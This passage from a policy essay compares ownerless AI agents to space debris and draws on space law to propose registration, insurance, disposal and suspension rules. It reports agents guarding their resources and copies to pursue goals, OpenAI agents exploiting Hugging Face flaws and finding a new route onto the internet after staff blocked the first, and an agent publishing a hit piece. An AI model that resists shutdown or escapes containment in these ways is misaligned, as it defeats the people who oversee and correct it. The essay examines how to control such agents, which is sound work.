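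Their test for abandonment would suit software agents well. A regulator would ask the registered owner to give the machine an instruction, and would treat the machine as abandoned if it did not obey in time. The regulator could repeat the test once a year or, for dangerous machines, continuously. Martin would fail the next test after his death even if nobody had told the regulator. However, he might have set up software to answer for him, so the test would need to require something only a living person could do.

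Bounties can also encourage people to produce what the state wants to eliminate. When the French authorities in Hanoi paid for rats' tails in 1902, some people began breeding rats. Copying software is much easier than breeding rats, and a hunter paid per copy could start a thousand copies of an agent and hand them in. Florida reduces this risk by paying only hunters under contract. An authority could do the same for agents, or pay a fixed sum for stopping an agent, however many copies it had.

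### Who pays and who may stop it

A simple rule would keep the last known deployer liable until they proved that the agent had stopped or that somebody else had taken it over. This would give a business a reason to switch off its agents before it closed. The rule would not help a victim if the deployer was anonymous or bankrupt, or had died leaving no money. A company could also transfer its riskiest agents to a subsidiary with no assets and then dissolve the subsidiary.

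A deposit or insurance policy would secure the money while the deployer could still be found. Suppose deployers abandon one agent in 10,000, and stopping each abandoned agent costs $5,000. A deposit that covered the full cost would tie up $5,000 for every agent, but an insurer would need to collect only about 50 cents per agent, plus its own expenses. Small deployers such as Ruth could therefore afford insurance much more easily.

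The harm that an abandoned agent might do before it stops is harder to price, because insurers have almost no past cases to work from. Governments have set deposits far too low in other fields. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2019 that bonds for oil and gas wells on federal land averaged $2,122 per well, while cleaning up a well cost between about $20,000 and $145,000. A host can demand proof of insurance only from its own customers, which leaves out people who run agents at home.

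Under state custody, an official would take charge of a stray agent until someone with a right to it came forward. Fagan's objection to state ownership has less force here, because the state would gain real control by ordering the host to suspend the agent and keep its files. Similarly, property law requires a restaurant to keep a wallet left behind for a time in case the owner returns. A host could hold the suspended agent for Martin's executor, who might need its business records. The state would do better not to run the agent in the meantime, since it could come to rely on the income.

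The law could instead let anyone stop an ownerless agent. This would be quick, but a business could falsely claim that a competitor's agent had no owner, and an amateur might damage the computers of an innocent company that the agent had broken into. Limiting the permission to hosts and to services where the agent has an account would be safer. They can already stop the agent on their own systems but may fear a lawsuit if they are wrong. A law could protect them if they notified the deployer, waited for a set period and then suspended the agent without deleting anything. In an emergency, they could suspend it first and notify the deployer afterwards.

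Parts of these proposals would work well together in Martin's case. The charity would complain to the host, which would write to Martin and suspend the agent when he did not reply. Insurance would pay the host's costs, and the executor could later recover the files or agree to their deletion. If Martin had merely been on holiday, the insurance could compensate him for the interruption. An expiry date on the agent's permissions might have stopped it before anyone complained.

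### Living with self-sustaining agents

These proposals all aim to find somebody responsible for an agent or to stop it. Dean Ball, in his essay on the July incident, argues that some agents will have no human owner whatever the law does, and that people will have to adapt to them as well as resist them. He does not think agents need to be conscious for this to happen. Any capable agent with a long-term goal may find it useful to protect its money, computing and copies, because losing them would make the goal harder to achieve.

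Ball would fight the agents that commit crimes and tolerate the others. He fears that a complete ban would shut self-sustaining agents out of lawful work and push them towards crime, much as he believes the war on drugs made the drug trade worse. He would give each agent a permanent identifier, even if it had no human behind it. Agents that broke the law would lose access to the legitimate economy, and the authorities would freeze their assets. Law-abiding agents could trade, but by default they could not buy houses or operate machines such as bulldozers. Ball compares the result to an ecosystem, in which trees produce oxygen for people without being paid. Agents might similarly provide cheap services to keep themselves running.

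Ball makes a good case that some agents with no reachable owner will exist, since a single determined person could release one. But the law may affect how many there are and how long they last. Ball admits he does not know whether operating without an owner will be profitable enough to support many agents. An agent that cannot find lawful work might turn to crime, as he fears, but it might also run out of money and stop.

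His plan also leaves open who would pay when a law-abiding agent made a costly mistake. An identifier would tell the victim which agent was responsible, but there would be nobody to sue, and the authorities could freeze the agent's money only if they could reach it. Fagan's concern about tax applies too, because avoiding tax would encourage more people to give up ownership on paper. To provide compensation, governments could require self-sustaining agents to carry insurance before they could trade. An insurer would probably insist on a way to stop the agent if it became too risky or its premiums went unpaid, so somebody would have both the power and a financial reason to switch off even an agent without an owner.

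## What the law of abandoned objects in orbit supports

An ownerless agent somewhat resembles a dead satellite, which keeps circling the Earth long after anyone has a use for it. A treaty on objects in space has covered responsibility, control and ownership since 1967. Lawmakers could usefully borrow some of its rules for agents, but it gives outsiders very little freedom to deal with what others have abandoned.

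### Zittrain's space junk

Zittrain compared AI agents to space junk in 2024, and explained why when Frazier interviewed him that October about his *Atlantic* essay. His main reason, in the transcript from Zittrain and colleagues, was that "space junk begets more space junk", because each collision produces fragments that can cause further collisions. He also called it a good example of "nobody being responsible for the problem". He compared the military's tracking of debris to an inventory of agents, which he thought would at least be a start. He said the tracking began in the late 1990s, but American forces had been cataloguing objects in orbit since the late 1950s.

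Zittrain was describing a hazard and did not mention space law in the interview. Other writing on AI and orbit tends to address other questions. *The Debris Loop*, a blog post, likens orbital debris to the mass of software people can now produce cheaply with AI. In *Autonomizing Outer Space*, Li (2025) asks who should pay when an AI system controlling a spacecraft causes an accident. Any assessment of whether space law is a good model for agents on Earth has to start with the treaties.

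### What the treaties require

If a Canadian company launches a satellite from Florida, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 (United Nations, 2008) requires Canada to authorise the company's activities in space and keep supervising them. Canada is also internationally responsible for those activities, as it would be for its own.

The Registration Convention, in force since 1976, requires a launching state to enter a satellite in a national register. A launching state is one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If a satellite has several launching states, they must agree on which one will register it. The state that registers the satellite is the state of registry, and it must give the United Nations the satellite's launching states, identifying number, date and place of launch, basic orbit and general function.

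Canada has to send these details to the UN only "as soon as practicable", so the satellite may already be in orbit when the UN receives them. The details do not include the company's name, so anyone who finds the satellite in the UN register learns which government to ask and must rely on that government to know the owner.

Canada keeps jurisdiction and control over the satellite while it is in space, and being there does not affect who owns it. Neither rule expires. If the company dissolves and the satellite stops transmitting, Canada still has jurisdiction, and the satellite passes to a new owner under ordinary property law, much as an agent would.

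The rules on compensation come mainly from the Liability Convention of 1972. If a satellite falls and damages something on the ground or hits an aircraft, its launching states must pay even if nobody was careless. Canada made the best-known claim of this kind after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. It asked for about C$6 million and settled for C$3 million in 1981.

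If the satellite damages another one in orbit, its launching states pay only if they or people they are responsible for were at fault. Fault can be very hard to prove. In February 2009 a dead Russian military satellite, Cosmos 2251, struck a working American one, Iridium 33, and the crash created roughly 2,000 fragments large enough to track. The Russian satellite could no longer steer, while the American one could have moved but did not. Neither government is known to have made a formal claim. *Incentivizing Active Debris Removal*, a law article, points out that the convention sets no standard for judging fault. Countries have not agreed on one since. According to the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), the space researcher Aaron Boley thinks very few rules exist for operating in space, even on who must move when two objects are about to collide.

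Victims also cannot claim under the convention themselves. A government must claim for them, normally within a year of the damage or of learning who was liable. If negotiations fail, a commission of three can decide the claim, but its decision is binding only if both governments have agreed that it should be. The convention does not cover damage to the launching state's own nationals. Perry (2025) explains in *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before* that the countries negotiating these rules worried mostly about pieces of foreign spacecraft landing on their territory, and that the rules have hardly changed since.

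A similar system would serve the charity in the earlier example badly. If the charity and Martin were both American, the charity would have no claim. If Martin were foreign, the charity would have to persuade its government to take up a case about 3,000 donor records. Even then, a copied list might not qualify as "damage", which the convention defines as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property.

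### Why outsiders cannot remove a dead satellite

Suppose a Japanese company has a spacecraft that can drag the dead Canadian satellite out of orbit. Canada still has jurisdiction and control over the satellite, even if it is useless and dangerous, so the usual reading of the treaty is that the company needs Canada's consent. The company would be wise to get the owner's consent as well. *Incentivizing Active Debris Removal* describes the state of registry's control as enduring and notes that the treaty provides no way to transfer or abandon it.

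Tian (2024), in *Further Development of International Space Law for ADR Activities*, treats this continuing control as a possible legal obstacle to removing another country's debris and warns that a country that tried to bypass it might appear threatening or even hostile. The fear is reasonable, because a spacecraft that can seize a dead satellite can also seize a working one. Newman and Cheney discuss this problem along with the lack of anyone to pay for removal and the shortage of tracking data good enough to do it safely.

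Some scholars think a country could remove another's satellite without consent in an emergency. General international law excuses a country for breaking an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. A dead satellite on course to hit a crewed space station might justify removal, but one that slightly raises the chance of a collision over the next century probably would not. No country has openly removed another's satellite on this ground.

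The treaties count the component parts of a space object as space objects, so a piece broken off the Canadian satellite would generally remain under Canadian control. But if a fragment can't be traced to a particular satellite, nobody knows whose consent to seek.

The liability rules also give both governments a reason to leave the satellite alone. If the Japanese spacecraft broke the satellite apart and the pieces hit something, Japan could be liable for the failed removal, and Canada would still be a launching state of the pieces. Countries have so far avoided most of these difficulties by working on their own debris. In January 2022 a Chinese spacecraft towed a dead Chinese navigation satellite out of the way, and in 2024 the company Astroscale inspected a spent Japanese rocket stage at close range for Japan's space agency.

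Force (2012) considers withdrawing the treaty's protection from objects that have become only debris. Somebody would then have to decide which objects those are, and a silent satellite may not be debris. NASA lost contact with its research satellite IMAGE in December 2005 and ended the mission, but in January 2018 an amateur astronomer found that it was transmitting again. A military satellite may also be silent on purpose. Similarly, an agent that has had no instructions for months may be abandoned, or it may be doing exactly what its deployer wanted.

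### Disposal rules

The space treaties never mention debris. Zannoni (2022), in *Out of sight, out of mind?*, observes that the drafters of the Outer Space Treaty did not anticipate how serious the problem would become, and perhaps could not have. The international rules on debris are mostly voluntary guidelines. AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African governments that advises on international law, describes them in a 2025 brief. For years the usual guideline was that a satellite should leave low orbit within 25 years of finishing its work.

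In 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio, made a stricter version compulsory, cutting the period to five years for satellites in orbits below 2,000 kilometres. The rule applies to satellites launched after 29 September 2024, including foreign ones whose operators want to serve American customers. An operator has to explain its disposal plan before it gets a licence, when it has the strongest reason to cooperate.

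The FCC's first fine over space debris went to Dish, a satellite television company. In 2012 Dish had agreed to eventually raise its satellite EchoStar-7 about 300 kilometres above its working orbit, out of the way of other satellites. The working orbit was far too high for the five-year rule to apply. In early 2022 Dish discovered that the satellite had too little fuel left, and it managed to raise it only about 122 kilometres. In October 2023 Dish admitted liability and agreed to pay $150,000, a trivial sum for a company with more than $16 billion in revenue the year before. The case mainly shows that a regulator can enforce a disposal plan against a named company. It also shows that a plan can fail if nobody checks until the end whether it is still possible.

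The FCC's power to make such rules is open to challenge. Congress founded the agency in 1934 to regulate communication by wire and radio, and other agencies oversee other parts of space activity (Harbert and Balakrishnan 2023). TechFreedom, which campaigns against what it sees as excessive regulation, calls the FCC's authority "shakier than ever" because courts have become less willing to defer to agencies (*FCC Continues to Ignore Warnings of Overreach on Orbital Debris Regulation*). The Commerce Department risked a similar challenge in June 2026 when it used export law to restrict Anthropic's models. A disposal rule for agents would be less open to challenge if Congress wrote it into a statute.

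Operators follow the guidelines more often than they used to. The European Space Agency reported in 2025 that about 90% of rocket bodies in low orbit were meeting the 25-year standard, and about 80% would leave within five years. It also warned that the amount of debris would keep growing even if all launches stopped, because breakups add debris faster than it falls out of orbit. The agency estimates that there are more than 1.2 million pieces larger than one centimetre. Mongabay's *Rush to put AI data centers in space poses poorly understood dangers* (2026) counts about 14,000 active satellites and cites estimates that the number could one day exceed 60,000.

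The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* traces an outsized share of the trackable debris to a few weapons tests in which governments shot down their own satellites. China's 2007 test alone produced more than 3,000 trackable pieces. Disposal rules for companies would not have prevented any of this debris. Similarly, one reckless release by a powerful organisation may matter more than good habits among thousands of agent deployers.

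### Rules for agents that satellites support

Space law gives some support to registering agents before they start. A country must authorise and supervise its companies' activities in space, and must register each object after launch. A regulator could likewise require approval before a dangerous agent starts and collect the remaining details soon afterwards. States have registered nearly 90% of the spacecraft ever launched, according to the UN's space office, although no international police force makes them do it. The UN's register need not name an object's operator, but a register of agents should name the deployer, because knowing only the country would be of little use to a victim.

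The treaties offer stronger support for responsibility that does not lapse. A government keeps its obligations for a satellite even after the satellite stops working or its operator goes bankrupt. The same principle supports keeping an ownerless agent's last known deployer liable.

Making governments pay for damage caused by abandoned agents is harder to justify. Canada can refuse to license a satellite, require insurance and watch a launch that takes months to prepare. It cannot do this for every agent that a Canadian starts from a laptop. Governments accepted liability for space objects when the United States and the Soviet Union launched nearly all of them, and they pass some of the cost on. American law, for example, requires launch companies to insure against claims by outsiders, up to $500 million. Governments could require similar insurance for agents without guaranteeing payment themselves.

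Lawmakers could also borrow the Registration Convention's duty to help identify objects. If a country cannot identify a space object that has damaged its property or may be hazardous, other countries must help as far as feasible, especially those with tracking equipment. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent to that equipment is the logs held by cloud companies and AI developers. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI voluntarily compared records and worked out whose agents had attacked. A law could require companies with relevant records to help identify a dangerous agent, with a court protecting the names of people who had done nothing wrong.

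Planned disposal also transfers well, and it should be easier for agents. Dish had to save fuel for a final manoeuvre, and any satellite in a high orbit stays there if its engine fails. An agent can instead stop by default. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving agents time limits so that they "shut down automatically if orphaned". It also recommends that an agent which directs others tell them to stop when it stops, and that platforms cap how many agents can run at once in case some fail to stop. Low orbits limit a dead satellite's time in space in a similar way. At about 400 kilometres up, the thin air drags it down within a few years, whereas at 800 kilometres it can stay for more than a century. A regulator could likewise prefer designs in which a failure ends the agent's run.

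The Outer Space Treaty also requires countries to act with "due regard" for one another's interests and to consult before an activity that might cause harmful interference. Agents share websites, mailboxes and software libraries, and what one leaves behind can affect others. The notes that grew into a message board for OpenAI's agents are a fair parallel to orbital debris. However, OpenAI's staff could not have learned from a general duty of due regard what to do about the notes, and governments have blown up satellites despite having that duty in orbit. Agents need more specific duties, such as reporting an escape and cleaning up files that other agents might use.

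### Where agents differ

Zittrain described an agent's motion as "Newtonian", meaning that once started, it continues without a further push. This is literally true of a satellite, which needs no fuel, payment or permission to stay in orbit, but only partly true of an agent, which needs electricity, a computer and a running model at every step. Paying for these ten years in advance makes the dependence less obvious but does not remove it. Agents usually need other services to cooperate as well. Desai and Riedl argue that the interfaces through which software sends requests to other software already limit what an agent can do. For example, an agent cannot order a thousand pizzas if the restaurant's system refuses. Such limits protect better against mistakes than against attacks, since OpenAI's agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get round them.

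Agents are harder to deal with than satellites because a copied agent can do everything the original could, while a collision between two satellites leaves thousands of fragments that cannot do a satellite's work. Zittrain's remark that junk begets junk fits only agents that copy themselves, start other agents or leave instructions behind, since agents do not multiply merely by running into each other. An agent can also change hosts in minutes, and the agents that Ball predicts in Hyperdimensional would be spread across many hosts at once. Ball distinguishes between law-abiding and criminal agents, but space law has no equivalent distinction because a dead satellite has no conduct to judge.

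Launching a satellite costs at least tens of thousands of dollars and usually far more, and there were only about 260 launch attempts worldwide in 2024, few enough for governments to inspect each one. Someone can start an AI agent at home for a few dollars without anyone noticing. The difference in numbers also makes small failure rates more serious for agents. If operators failed to dispose of 1% of today's 14,000 active satellites, they would leave behind 140 more dead ones, whereas if 1% of ten million agents kept running past their expiry dates, there would be 100,000 to find.

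Radar can follow most objects in low orbit that are larger than about ten centimetres, and their paths are fairly predictable, so someone harmed by a satellite would have an orbit to trace back to a launch. No equivalent system tracks AI agents. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the target of the angry posts mentioned earlier, who had rejected the agent's code, reports that the agent's operator stayed anonymous even after coming forward.

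A dead satellite also does not resist removal, whereas OpenAI's agents soon found a new way onto the internet after staff had closed the first. An agent that manages its deployer's email might also read a legal notice before the deployer does and react to it. An authority may therefore need to suspend a dangerous agent before telling anyone, which would be pointless with a satellite.

The comparison with objects in orbit makes jurisdiction over agents look harder to establish than it is. No country has sovereignty over outer space, which is why the treaties tie jurisdiction to a register. An agent runs on a computer that is almost always in some country's territory. A British court can order a host in London to suspend a foreigner's agent without asking the foreigner's government. Space law also gives the local government more authority over an object once it has landed, and an agent running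 on a computer in a country's territory is in a similar position. Under the Rescue Agreement of 1968, a country that finds a hazardous piece of a spacecraft on its soil can notify the launching state, which must remove the danger under the "direction and control" of the country where the piece was found.

Data centres in orbit could become an exception, because the space treaties would apply directly to an agent running in one. In November 2025 a company called Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip, and Mongabay describes plans for orbital AI data centres on a far larger scale. The satellite's state of registry would have jurisdiction over the machine, and no other country could send officials to unplug it. But the operator on the ground could still cut off the agent by radio, so a court with power over the operator could usually get the agent shut down.

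### Stopping an agent needs other grounds

Space law does not support the idea that anyone may shut down an agent because its owner has abandoned it. Applied closely to agents, it would leave control with the owner's government and require outsiders to ask permission. That rule suits satellites because breaking one up can endanger everyone in nearby orbits for decades, and seizing one can look like an act of war. Suspending an agent, by contrast, creates no debris, and the host can keep its files and restart it if the decision was wrong.

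The authority to stop an agent has to come from outside space law. A host can rely on its contract with the customer and its control of its own machines. Officials need a statute or a court order, such as the warrants that let the FBI delete PlugX from hacked computers. For an agent whose owner cannot be found, the treaty on shipwrecks is a better model than the space treaties, because it lets a country remove a hazard without owning it and makes the insurer pay. Compensation needs firmer rules than those for collisions in orbit, where governments have hardly used the fault standard in more than fifty years.

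Copying the rule that the state of registry keeps control of a space object could even make dangerous agents harder to stop. If the country that registered an agent had exclusive authority over it, a fraudster could register the agent in the country with the weakest checks and run it on a server in Texas. The host would need that country's consent to shut the agent down, and the agent could empty bank accounts in the meantime. Shipowners already use flags of convenience, registering vessels in countries with lighter rules. Registration should therefore establish who must answer for an agent, but courts wherever the agent runs or does harm should still be able to have it stopped.
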